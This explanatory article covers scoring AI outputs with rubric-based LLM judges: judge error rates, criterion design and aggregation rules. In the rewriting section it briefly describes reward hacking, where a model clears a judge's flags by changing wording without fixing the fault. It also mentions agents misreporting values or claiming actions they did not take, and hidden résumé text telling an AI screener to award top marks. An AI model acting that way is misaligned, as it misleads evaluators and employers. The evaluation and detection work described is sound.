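# Turning rubric violations into risk scores and human review decisions for AI outputs

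## What a rubric-based risk score measures

Rubric-based evaluation tests an AI system by asking the same list of yes/no questions about each of its outputs. An output may be one answer, one conversation or one complete run of a software agent. Each question, or criterion, describes one kind of failure, such as giving a wrong drug dose or ignoring a remark that hints at suicide. Because a research group or company may have tens of thousands of outputs to grade, the grader is often another language model, called the judge. Adding up the judge's answers for one output gives a risk score, usually between 0 and 1.

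A flag records that the judge classified an output as containing a failure, while a violation is a failure that is actually present. When a person reads a flagged output and finds the failure, the flag becomes a confirmed violation. A risk score counts flags, so every mistake the judge makes affects the score.

### One case: RubRIX

*RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a score of this kind for chatbot answers to people who look after relatives with dementia. Working with clinicians, the researchers marked whatever seemed risky in models' answers to 152 caregiving questions, sorted the risks into five dimensions, and wrote 29 yes/no questions to cover them. Four questions concern inattention, such as missed signs of distress or danger. Six concern bias and stigma, and seven concern inaccurate information. Five cover "uncritical affirmation", where the chatbot agrees with a harmful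 belief, such as that asking for help means failure. The last seven cover "epistemic arrogance", which includes making overconfident claims about a diagnosis and failing to refer the caregiver to a professional.

Six language models then answered posts by real caregivers, 10,321 from a forum of the Alzheimer's Association and 10,017 from a Reddit group on caregiving of all kinds. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was not among the six, served as the judge. For each answer it returned a 1 (risk present) or a 0 on every question, quoted the words behind each flag and recommended improvements. The score is a simple proportion:

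RubRIX score = number of flags ÷ 29

One flag therefore adds 0.034 to an answer's score. On the dementia posts, the first answers of GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.043 and those of MedAlpaca, a small model adapted to medicine, averaged 0.107. Multiplying by 29 gives about 1.3 and 3.1 flags per answer, with the other four models in between. Even an average as low as 0.043 thus means more than one flag per answer. A score of 0.107 does not mean a 10.7 percent chance of harm. An answer would score 1 only if it failed in all 29 ways at once, which no plausible answer does, so real scores cluster near the bottom of the scale. The average also doesn't show how flags are spread across answers. An average of 1.3 could mean one or two flags on nearly every answer, or thirteen flags on one answer in ten.

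All 29 questions count equally, although the first asks whether the answer missed signs that the caregiver might self-harm and the last asks whether it hedged enough on uncertain matters. An answer whose only fault is overlooking a suicidal remark therefore gets a lower risk score (0.034) than a harmless answer that is overconfident in two ways (0.069). Goel and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no marks may obscure differences in severity, frequency and later effects. Weighting questions by severity is one possible remedy. A single sentence can also draw more than one flag. Goel and colleagues' example of epistemic arrogance, "This behavior definitely means late-stage dementia", could count both as an overconfident diagnosis and as insufficient hedging.

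*Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, describes the score as the prevalence of the failures in the rubric, not a severity-weighted measure of clinical risk. It also calculates the score differently, by taking the share of flags within each dimension and then averaging the five shares. One inattention flag therefore adds 0.05 (a quarter of a fifth), and one inaccuracy flag adds 0.029 (a seventh of a fifth). Scores from the two papers are on different scales, although they share a name and a rubric.

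The follow-up also compared the score with human opinion. The team told three models to play different supporting roles, and 125 online participants rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and sincerity. The "Coach" role, which gives direct advice, had the highest overall rating, 3.81 out of 5. But on posts that asked only for information, GPT-4o-mini had a mean risk score of 0.103 in that role and 0.055 with no role. The participants were not dementia caregivers, and people may well like an overconfident answer, so the ratings do not prove the rubric wrong. However, they do show that we can't infer from a low risk score that users find an answer good, or the reverse.

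### Why agreement with the judge is not enough

To validate the judge, three RubRIX authors marked its assessments of 150 randomly chosen answers as right or wrong. They initially agreed with the judge on 137, and on 133 (88.7 percent) after discussing the cases together. In further checks, agreement was 90.5 percent on 100 new answers, 88 percent when two outside researchers reviewed the original 150, and 94.7 percent when two clinicians from the team reviewed parts of that set.

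These figures give the judge general support, but they cannot be used to calculate its error rate. Each reviewer gave a single verdict on an assessment made up of 29 decisions. A verdict of "wrong" could mean that the judge raised a false flag, missed a violation or did both, and the 17 disagreements do not separate these cases. Reviewers also saw the judge's work. A false flag is fairly easy to catch this way because it comes with a quotation to check, but to find a missed violation, the reviewer has to read the answer afresh with all 29 questions in mind. Some of the 133 agreements may therefore include assessments that missed violations the reviewers did not notice either.

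Measuring raw agreement on single questions would not be much more informative, because most answers to most questions are "no". The judge flagged about two questions in 29 on the first answers to the dementia posts. If that is close to the truth, a judge that answered "no" to everything would be right about 93 percent of the time and would never find a violation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports this problem. Some judges gave largely the same grades, but their agreement was close to zero after correcting for chance.

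We need a count of each kind of error. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for a simpler task, in which the judge decides only whether each answer conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4-1-fast, used the same short prompt, and human annotators supplied the reference labels.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Grok-4-1-fast as judge |
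|---|---|---|
| Violation, flagged | 983 | 826 |
| Violation, not flagged (miss) | 115 | 272 |
| No violation, flagged (false positive) | 268 | 134 |
| No violation, not flagged | 1,990 | 2,123 |
| Agreement with humans | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 75.2% |
| Specificity | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Precision | 78.6% | 86.0% |

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags. GPT-4o-mini flagged 983 of 1,098, or 89.5 percent, and missed the other 115, a miss rate of 10.5 percent. Specificity is the share of violation-free answers that the judge leaves alone. GPT-4o-mini left alone 1,990 of 2,258, or 88.1 percent, and wrongly flagged the other 268, a false positive rate of 11.9 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which was 983 of 1,251, or 78.6 percent.

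The two judges have almost the same agreement rate, about 88 percent, but Grok misses more than twice as many violations and GPT-4o-mini raises twice as many false flags. The agreement rate alone doesn't show this difference.

The false positive rate is the share of clean answers that a judge flags, and people often confuse it with the share of flags that are false. For GPT-4o-mini, the first is 12 percent and the second is 21 percent, and the gap widens as violations become rarer. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded 10,000 answers of which only 200 contained a violation, it would flag about 179 of the 200 and about 1,163 of the 9,800 clean answers. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would drop to 13 percent. Precision measured on a test set full of violations is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

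The human labels also have limits. The two annotators had written the questions themselves, and they agreed on 82 percent of the 270 answers they cross-checked. Raad and colleagues also excluded answers that the annotators had labeled partly aligned from the table's counts, so the table describes the judges on the clearer cases.

### Scores after rewriting

RubRIX's main result is how much risk scores changed when models revised their answers using the judge's feedback. After the judge graded an answer, the model that wrote it received the judge's flags, quotations and recommendations, along with the rubric's definitions, and wrote a new version for the judge to grade. In the results table, average scores fell for every model on both sets of posts, by between 24.7 and 97.8 percent. The abstract of the version that Goel and colleagues published in July 2026 gives a narrower range of 45 to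 98 percent. Medichat, a medical model, had the smallest fall, from about 1.8 flags per answer to 1.3 on the general caregiving posts. GPT-4o-mini had the largest, from 1.3 flags per answer to about one flag in 34 answers on the same posts.

The figures for separate dimensions do not quite fit these totals. On the dementia posts, every model's score fell by at least 58 percent in every dimension, yet three models' overall scores fell by only 51 to 54 percent. A total cannot fall by a smaller percentage than every one of its parts, so at least one set of figures cannot be a plain comparison of averages.

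A larger problem is that the same judge guided the rewriting and measured its success. A model can clear a flag by fixing the failure or by changing only the wording that triggered the flag. Adding a line like "this may vary, so please consult a doctor" could clear several epistemic arrogance questions while leaving bad advice in place. Violations the judge missed the first time produced no feedback, and those it missed again counted in neither score. The judge was not one of the six models, so none of them graded its own answers, but that does not address this problem.

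*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), an older experiment on essays, shows how far such a score can drift from human grades. The same language model served as the author, which edited the essays, and as the judge, which gave feedback on them. The judge scored the original essays much as human graders did, but it scored the edited ones well above the human grades. A language model judge that took no part in the feedback stayed close to the human grades. The size of the effect does not carry over to RubRIX, which used a different task and a judge model separate from the writers. Even so, the rewritten answers should be graded by a person or system that took no part in the feedback.

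RubRIX includes one such check, in which clinicians compared 50 pairs of first answers and rewrites, drawn from all six models and both sets of posts, without knowing which model had written them. They found "modest yet consistent" gains in empathy and in acknowledging the caregiver's distress. Some gains were serious. When one caregiver mentioned that their father spoke of wanting to kill himself, GPT-4o-mini's first answer ignored this, welcomed the idea of doubling the father's pain medication and listed types of catheter. The rewrite addressed the suicidal remark first and warned against doubling the dose. In other pairs, the clinicians found errors that the rewrite had kept or introduced. For instance, MedAlpaca told a caregiver about a "sunshine list", which may not exist, for gaining privileges at a care facility.

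The clinicians' review makes it credible that rewriting helped, at least with tone and in some dangerous cases. But the "modest" improvement it describes gives little support for a fall as large as 97 percent, and a qualitative reading of 50 pairs cannot measure the rate of real violations before and after rewriting.

### Two uses of a score

People use risk scores to choose which outputs a person should read and to report how a system behaves. The first use requires that the selected outputs include the violations. False positives take up reviewers' time, but reviewers discard them. In a report, no reviewer removes the false positives, so the reported number has to be close to the true value.

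*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that store information from earlier tasks, uses a judge that is good at selecting answers for human review but poor at estimating how often violations occur. A human annotator checked 855 answers that agents gave with their memory switched on and found 177 of them unsafe. The judge had flagged 175 of these 177, along with 112 safe answers. A reviewer who read only the flagged answers would skip two thirds of the total and miss two violations. However, the flags give a violation rate of 33.6 percent, compared with 20.7 percent from the annotator, so the study calls its published rates upper bounds. The judge's accuracy also varied by setting. Nine in ten flags were right on a collection of real company emails, but fewer than half were right on simulated work at a university registrar's office. Any difference in flag rates between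 these two settings would therefore partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

A judge can also get the total number of violations almost right while misjudging many individual answers. With a slightly longer prompt, a third judge in UDHRBench, Gemini-2.5-flash, flagged 1,095 of 3,356 answers, and human annotators found violations in 1,098. But 195 of the flags were false and 198 violations went unflagged, so a reviewer who relied on the flags would miss 18 percent of the violations. The totals were close only because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. On a set with a smaller share of violations, the same judge would raise more false flags than it missed violations, and the reported rate would be too high.

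## Writing criteria that can be counted, and checking how well they are graded

Adding up flags makes sense only if each flag stands for one failure and the judge is reasonably accurate on every criterion. The wording of the criteria affects both, so writing and checking them comes before any large-scale grading.

### What a criterion needs

A criterion should describe one failure. One RubRIX question covers incorrect information on "treatments, medications, diagnoses, or comorbidities". A "yes" doesn't show which of these the answer got wrong, and an answer with a wrong drug and a wrong diagnosis gets the same single flag as an answer with one mistake. If a criterion instead joins failures with "and", as in "gives a wrong dose and omits the warning", some judges will flag an answer with only the wrong dose and others won't. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic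 Knowledge* (2026) therefore requires rubric writers to split any criterion that joins conditions with "and". However, every extra question is another chance for a false flag.

Every rubric question should be worded so that "yes" means failure. Many rubrics mix desirable and undesirable features, so the judge needs careful instructions to keep them apart. A judge that confuses them flags good answers and passes bad ones. The grading prompt in *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of rubrics, applies the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information" to a chatbot that has correctly warned against smoking. The right verdict is "not met", even though the answer is good. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, needs several paragraphs of instructions to make the same point. RubRIX avoids this problem because all 29 of its questions describe failures.

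The meaning of a published error rate also depends on which result counts as positive. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, counts a correct answer as positive, so its "false negatives" (10.8 percent of answers) are correct answers that the judge marked as incorrect. When "yes" means failure, these are false positives. The judge agreed with human raters on 88.3 percent of answers. The raters found 28.0 percent of answers incorrect, and the judge caught 27.1 of those 28.0 points, which gives a sensitivity of 97 percent. Of the 72.0 percent that were correct, the judge wrongly rejected 10.8 points, which gives a specificity of 85 percent.

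The judge also needs a "does not apply" option. RubRIX's judge can answer only 0 or 1. On the question about inaccurate links, an answer without links gets a 0, and so does an answer whose links all work. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain links, and 5 of those 10 have a wrong one. The failure rate is 5 percent across all answers but 50 percent across answers with links. A system that gives links more often would have a higher failure rate across all answers even if its links were equally reliable. The missing option also makes the judge look more accurate than it is. If the judge wrongly flags 2 of the 5 answers with good links, its false positive rate is 40 percent among answers with links, but only 2 percent (2 of 95) when the 90 answers without links are included. A wrong "does not apply" can hide a violation, so the evaluator should count it as a miss.

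Finally, each criterion needs a stated unit for counting violations. An answer with wrong doses in three separate sentences has three violations if the unit is the sentence, but only one if the unit is the answer. Counting by sentence tends to give long answers more flags than short ones. For software agents, the unit is often the whole run, because some failures, such as placing an order without first checking a test result, can't be identified from any single step. The judge then has to see the whole run.

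### One mistake, several flags

Suppose a chatbot tells a caregiver to give twice the prescribed dose of a sedative. A grader could flag the answer on three RubRIX questions, which cover inaccurate care practices (such as unsafe techniques), incorrect medical information (such as wrong dosages), and missing medical information (such as omitted warnings). With all three flags, the answer would score 3 ÷ 29, or 0.103, the same as an answer with three unrelated failures. Goel and colleagues used small trials to find and reduce overlaps between questions, but these three still overlap.

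Comparing the wording of two criteria may not reveal that they flag the same failure. The filter in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) treats a new criterion as overlapping if it has the same intent as an existing one, if either contains the other, or if the existing one covers at least 70 percent of its meaning. The questions on care practices and medical information would probably pass this filter, because they overlap only on certain answers. Comparing the flags is more informative. RubRIX's judge quotes the words behind each flag, so an evaluator can list the pairs of flags that rest on the same words and check whether one correction would clear both. Correcting the sedative dose would clear both the care practice and medical information flags, so they record one failure. If the corrected answer still didn't mention that sedatives can cause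 falls, the missing warning would be a separate violation.

The remedy is to state in each question which errors it covers. For example, dose errors could count only under the question on medical information, and the question on care practices could exclude medication. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* similarly allows each factual claim to appear in only one criterion, because repeating a claim inflates the penalty for a single error.

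*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) argues for keeping some overlap between criteria. Its method collects criteria from language models playing different roles and removes only word-for-word duplicates. Similar criteria that several roles suggest independently may be important, and a model that merges them could introduce its own bias. This is a fair reason to be careful when drafting a rubric, but when flags are summed, overlapping criteria give some failures extra weight that nobody chose. An evaluator who wants a dose error to count three times can assign that weight explicitly.

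Language models are not dependable reviewers of rubrics. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) planted defects, such as compound and redundant criteria, in 60 rubrics written by human experts. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect, if any, in both the altered and the original rubrics. It was right 56.7 percent of the time and recognised only 18 percent of the original rubrics as sound.

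### How false flags add up

Even well-written criteria produce some false flags, and a long rubric gives the judge many chances to raise one. Let *n* be the number of criteria and *f* the false positive rate on each. For an output with no failures at all, and with errors that are independent of one another:

average number of false flags = *n* × *f*

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

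If each of 29 criteria has a false positive rate of 2 percent, an output with no violations gets 0.58 flags on average and has a 44 percent chance of at least one. Halving the rate to 1 percent lowers that chance to 25 percent.

| Number of criteria | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 29 | 14% | 25% | 44% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% | 64% |

With 29 criteria, the false-positive rate on each would have to be under 0.18 percent to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a faultless output below 5 percent. A judge that correctly passes 98 percent of clean cases on each criterion would flag nearly half of all faultless outputs.

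The 2 percent false positive rate is an illustration, not an estimate for RubRIX. If it applied there, nearly half of the 1.3 flags on GPT-4o-mini's average first answer would be false. After rewriting, that model averaged about one flag per 34 answers, so the judge's false positive rate on those answers cannot have been much above 0.1 percent. However, the model had revised them to satisfy this judge, and the rate may have been higher on its first answers.

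Errors are rarely independent. Correlation leaves the average at 0.58 false flags per output but changes how the flags are spread. Suppose a judge that misreads an answer raises every flag in one of RubRIX's five dimensions, and that this happens independently in 2 percent of cases for each dimension. Then only about 10 percent of faultless outputs get a false flag (1 − 0.98⁵), but each of these gets at least four. If all 29 errors came together, 2 percent of faultless outputs would get the maximum score of 1 and the rest would get 0. If no two errors fell on the same output, 58 percent of faultless outputs would have one flag.

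Clustered errors therefore affect fewer outputs but give some of them high scores, which makes those outputs more likely to reach a human reviewer. Evaluators can check which case applies by taking outputs that people have found faultless and counting how many have at least one flag.

### An experiment with planted faults

Misses are harder to measure than false positives because someone has to know that a failure is there. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, dealt with this by planting the failures. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which AI agents look up test results and place orders in a simulated health record. From these, Ghafouri made 416 copies, each with one planted fault.

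The study compared the benchmark's own grader, a rule-based checker and six language-model judges. The grader compares answers to questions with reference answers and applies rules to clinical orders. The checker's code verifies, for instance, that the agent looked up the required laboratory result before placing an order. The judges received the full run, and the last column below gives their majority verdict.

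| Planted fault | Faulty runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
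| Action claimed but not done | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader had the highest overall detection rate, 91 percent, yet it accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check. Those runs had the same order and final answer as the correct version. The grader caught every other fault, so its overall rate depends entirely on the share of planted faults that were skipped checks. If that share had been half, the rate would have been 50 percent.

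Combining the checker with the majority vote of the judges raised detection to 97 percent, without using the benchmark's reference answers. The judges caught all of the wrong codes, which the checker missed entirely, but the checker caught twice as many misreported values. For every kind of fault except misreported values, one of the two caught all cases, so the remaining 3 percent, about a dozen runs, must all involve misreported values.

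Adding more judges helped much less. The average judge caught 84 percent of the faults, and a majority vote caught 87 percent. If six judges had each caught 84 percent independently, at least four would have caught the same fault about 94 percent of the time. On misreported values, the average judge caught 49 percent but the majority vote caught only 35 percent, because voting lowers the catch rate when most judges miss a fault. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that different judges tend to fail on the same items.

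The detection rates need to be read alongside a false positive rate, but the study could not measure one for the combined method. Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if both the grader and the checker had passed it, so neither could produce a false positive on that set. The combined method's false positive rate could therefore be higher in ordinary use. The individual judges wrongly flagged between 1 and 14 percent of the correct runs. The faults were also artificial, one per run, in a single simulated environment, but skipped checks do occur in unaltered runs. Among 587 such runs that the grader had accepted, the checker flagged 9 (1.5 percent) in which the agent was right to place no order but had not looked up the result that justified this.

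The experiment also tested how much of the run a judge needs to see. Judges that saw only the task and the final answer flagged 56 percent of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. Judges that also saw the agent's actions and the data returned by the health record, but not the agent's reasoning, flagged 7 percent of the correct runs and were far better at distinguishing faulty runs from correct ones.

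The wording of the question may also affect the verdict. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record. With a narrower question, such as "Does the reported value differ from the record?", the judge might have flagged these cases. The study did not test this directly. It gave judges a safety checklist, which had only a small effect, but they still returned one overall verdict per run.

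### Why an accurate total is not enough

Many validation studies compare total scores, which can hide errors on single criteria. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of using language models to grade free-text answers. In the "single rubric" method, the model reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one step. In the "list of items" method, it answers one yes/no question at a time, and a program adds up the results. The report measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's total and the experts' total, adjusted so that different scoring scales are comparable.

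On 48 biology answers with 1 to 22 items each, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.120 with the single rubric and 0.144 with the list, a difference well within the margin of error. The weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 with the single rubric to 0.155 with the list. Across four sets of tasks, the single rubric did best overall, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. This is reasonable advice for someone who only needs a total, but an evaluator who needs to know which failures occurred has to look at the separate decisions.

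Opposite errors can cancel within one output's total, just as they can across a set of outputs. On a ten-item list, a judge that wrongly accepts two items and wrongly rejects two others makes four mistakes but still gets the total right. The error in the total is the difference between the number of wrong acceptances and the number of wrong rejections, so it can be smaller than the number of items graded wrongly.

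Grading also looks more accurate on longer lists because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total. Suppose a judge gets one decision in ten wrong, independently and equally often in each direction. The average error on the total is about 8 percent of the scale with 5 items and about 5 percent with 20, although the judge is equally unreliable on each item. Dev and colleagues found that the list method's error fell as lists grew longer. We would expect this from cancellation alone, so it does not show that the model graded each item more accurately.

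*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) and several other studies look for ways to evaluate LLM judges without human labels, but finding errors on single items requires knowing the right answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers from known parts, so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded 180 of them on ten items each. Its totals correlated at 0.92 with the true totals, and it was wrong on only 4.7 percent of items. Nearly all of its errors were false acceptances, as it accepted 10.4 percent of absent items but rejected only 0.1 percent of present ones. If a missing item is the violation, the judge missed about one violation in ten and raised almost no false flags.

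The mistakes were also concentrated in a few checklist items, with five of the 130 accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. Each item applied to about 14 answers, so the judge was wrong more than a third of the time on those five and about 3.5 percent of the time on the rest. Rewriting the five items could remove almost 30 percent of the errors, but neither the correlation nor the overall error rate shows which items they are.

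### Checking each criterion before adding them up

To check the judge's grading, people first label a sample of outputs by hand. They should answer every criterion for every output, marking "does not apply" where needed, without seeing the judge's answers. For *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, two oncology fellows independently graded 424 criteria across 40 questions. This gives 424 decisions to compare with the judge's, instead of the 40 that a single verdict per answer would give. It also shows how often the fellows disagreed, which helps in deciding how much agreement to expect from a judge.

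The sample must contain enough violations of each kind to estimate the judge's sensitivity. If a failure occurs in 2 percent of outputs, a random sample of 200 will contain about four cases, which is too few. Evaluators can add outputs with planted faults, as Ghafouri did, or outputs that users complained about. They should not look for extra violations only among outputs the judge flagged, because this leaves out the violations it missed and makes its sensitivity look too high. Part of the sample must still be random so that evaluators can measure false positives under ordinary conditions.

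The next step is to compute each criterion's sensitivity and specificity, using only the outputs it applies to. The figures below are invented, with 50 violations and 150 clean outputs per criterion.

| Criterion | Violations flagged | Clean outputs flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a wrong dose | 47 of 50 | 1 of 150 | 94% | 99.3% |
| Omits an important warning | 24 of 50 | 2 of 150 | 48% | 98.7% |
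| Hedges too little | 44 of 50 | 36 of 150 | 88% | 76% |

The dose criterion is ready to use, though its error rates are still uncertain. The grader flagged 47 of 50 violations, so its true sensitivity is plausibly between 84 and 98 percent. It raised one false flag in 150 cases, so its false positive rate could be as high as 3.7 percent, which would be far too high if it held for all 29 criteria.

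The judge misses half of the violations of the warning criterion. Dropping the criterion would be a poor solution, because a missing warning can be dangerous. The evaluator could instead list the warnings the judge should look for, or have a program or a person check for them. Ghafouri's results support choosing a grader for each criterion separately, since simple programs caught every skipped laboratory check and language models caught every wrong code. The choice of model also matters. MedGemma, a medical model, caught 78 percent of all planted faults but missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses.

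The hedging criterion would falsely flag 24 percent of clean outputs, about as many as 29 independent criteria with a 1 percent false positive rate each would flag together. A narrower question, such as whether the answer presents an uncertain diagnosis as definite, might work better. If it doesn't, the evaluator should drop the criterion.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) tries to identify weak criteria without hand labels, and drops those on which several judges disagree. On one benchmark this raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, so disagreement between judges is a useful sign of a weak criterion. But the judges still answered "yes" more often than people did, and the filter would miss criteria on which all judges make the same mistake.

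In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying the wording of rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with one another but no more with people. After rewriting a criterion, the evaluator should therefore test it against hand labels on outputs not used in the rewriting. Criteria that pass can go into the score. The evaluator should also publish a list of dropped criteria, since a low score doesn't rule out failures that the rubric no longer covers.

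## Combining violations into one score per output

Once an evaluator has criteria that the judge grades well, a rule has to turn the judge's verdicts into one number per output. The choice of rule matters most when outputs fail in different ways. For example, two invented chatbot answers to caregivers are both graded on 29 criteria. Answer A gets one flag, on a critical criterion, for overlooking a remark about suicide. Answer B gets three flags for minor faults such as hedging too little. Each answer passes criteria that the other fails, so their order depends on how much weight the rule gives to overlooking the remark compared with three minor faults. If B had also overlooked a remark about suicide, any sensible rule would rate B at least as risky as A.

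The evaluator should write down how to make that comparison and have a program do the arithmetic. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), six language models compared pairs of outputs on five yes/no criteria. They were told to name a winner only if one output did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, and to make no choice if the criteria conflicted. The models handled every clear pair correctly. But on 1,345 conflicting pairs, they named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the model, and tended to favour the output that passed more criteria. Models that reason before answering apply a stated rule better, but reasoning cannot supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out.

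### Adding up flags

The simplest rule, which Goel and colleagues use for RubRIX, is the share of criteria flagged:

share flagged = number of flags ÷ number of criteria

A scores 1 ÷ 29, or 0.034, and B scores 3 ÷ 29, or 0.103. The rule treats all violations as equally bad, so B's risk score is three times A's.

A weighted share gives each criterion a weight for its severity:

weighted share = sum of the weights of flagged criteria ÷ sum of all weights

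Suppose 2 of the 29 criteria are critical and have a weight of 10, while the other 27 have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 47. A now scores 10 ÷ 47, or 0.213, and B scores 3 ÷ 47, or 0.064, which reverses their order.

However, enough minor flags can still outweigh a critical one. An answer with ten minor flags scores 10 ÷ 47, the same as A, and an eleventh flag puts it ahead. Under this formula, some number of minor faults is as bad as one missed suicide warning, and the weights set that number at ten. To keep minor flags from ever matching a critical one, the evaluator would have to give each critical criterion a weight above 27, the total for all the minor ones. With a weight of 28, A scores 0.337 and B scores 0.036. But each minor flag then adds only 0.012, so answers without a critical flag crowd together near the bottom of the scale.

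### Letting the worst flag dominate

Another approach scores each output by its most severe flag and ignores the rest. If critical flags have a severity of 0.9 and minor ones 0.1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1. This suits cases where one serious fault is enough to make an output unsafe to use. However, an output with one minor flag gets the same score, 0.1, as an output with twenty. An evaluator who uses this approach to order outputs for review can break ties by the number of flags.

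A rule known as noisy-OR lets every flag count but gives severe ones far more influence. Each flag gets a probability *p* that it points to real harm, so the chance that the flag is harmless is 1 − *p*. The score is the chance that at least one flag points to harm:

noisy-OR = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … , with one factor for each flag

With *p* = 0.9 for critical flags and 0.1 for minor ones, A scores 0.90. B scores 1 − 0.9³, or 0.27.

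Because *p* is a probability, it can include the chance that the judge is wrong. Suppose only half of the judge's flags for missed suicide warnings are correct, and a warning the chatbot did miss leads to harm nine times in ten. Then *p* is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. This is useful only if the evaluator has measured the judge's precision on outputs like those the judge will grade.

Noisy-OR also assumes that flags are independent. If B's three flags all come from one badly worded sentence, the chance of harm is closer to 0.10 than to 0.27, so this rule also double counts. Minor flags still accumulate, with ten scoring 0.65 and 22 scoring slightly above A's 0.90.

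Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, slows this accumulation. ResumeShield is an open-source tool that looks for hidden instructions in job applications, such as white text telling an AI screener to give the candidate top marks. Its detectors report findings of different severities, and the tool sorts them from most to least severe. The worst finding sets the starting score. Each later finding, with severity *w*, then adds half of what it would add under noisy-OR:

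new score = old score + ½ × *w* × (1 − old score)

A has only one flag, so it stays at 0.90. B starts at 0.10, then rises to 0.145 with its second flag and 0.188 with its third.

Barach chose this form because a false alarm harms a genuine applicant, so weak signals alone should not push a document to the top of the scale. The halving makes it harder for weak signals to do this but does not prevent it. ResumeShield labels a document malicious at 0.70, which takes 23 findings of severity 0.1, compared with 12 under noisy-OR. In Barach's test on 104 synthetic documents, the tool raised no false alarms on clean résumés, but that result depends on the detectors as well as the formula. An evaluator who wants a guarantee can cap the score of any output with only minor flags.

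### All-must-pass rules

Under an all-must-pass rule, any flag fails the output. A and B both fail, so the result doesn't show which is worse. This rule makes sense when an output is useless unless every part of it is right. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical AI systems, reports PhysicianBench results this way, counting a case as a success only if the system passes every checkpoint.

False flags add up over a long rubric and now cause correct outputs to fail. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem can be.

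Their main experiment used reports on the security of simulated cloud systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. A language model wrote a rubric of about eight checks for each system, and only 2 of 36 correct reports passed. Most of the checks that correct reports failed were for something the task had never required, such as a recommendation to turn off anonymous access. Allowing each report one failed check let 25 of the correct reports pass, without any change to the judge's answers. Having a model reword the rubric over three rounds made no difference.

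The pattern was similar on answers that human annotators had checked for invented content. With three general checks, 77.5 percent of faithful answers passed and the judge caught 92.5 percent of unfaithful ones. With ten checks, the judge caught slightly more unfaithful answers, 95.0 percent, but only 41.2 percent of faithful answers passed. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75 percent of faithful answers passed.

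Allowing one failure would reduce false alarms on a long risk rubric too. In the earlier example of 29 criteria with a 2 percent false positive rate, 44 percent of faultless outputs got at least one flag, but only 11 percent would get two or more. The allowance must not cover critical criteria, though, because Answer A has only one flag and would pass.

Asgari and colleagues also give a simple way to find which checks cause false alarms. When an output fails several checks, they assign each failed check an equal share of the failure, so with four failed checks each gets a quarter. This equal split is the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Adding up a check's shares over outputs that people judged correct gives its contribution to the false alarms, and doing the same over flawed outputs gives its contribution to the correct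 detections.

### A total with a veto

A veto applies the all-must-pass idea to critical criteria only, and lets the others add up:

score = 1 if any critical criterion has a flag; otherwise, the share flagged

A scores 1 and B scores 0.103. No number of minor flags can bring B level with A.

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, use a veto on a scale where high scores are good. Consultants marked each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria, and automatic checks tested specific facts and figures. The relaxed score is the average of two percentages: the share of automatic checks passed and the consultants' mean mark divided by 3. The strict score is the same, except that it drops to 0 if any of the five marks is 0. A report that passes every automatic check and gets marks of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 has a relaxed score of 90 and a strict score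 of 0. A report that passes half of the checks and gets 1 on every criterion scores about 42 on both, so the veto reverses their order.

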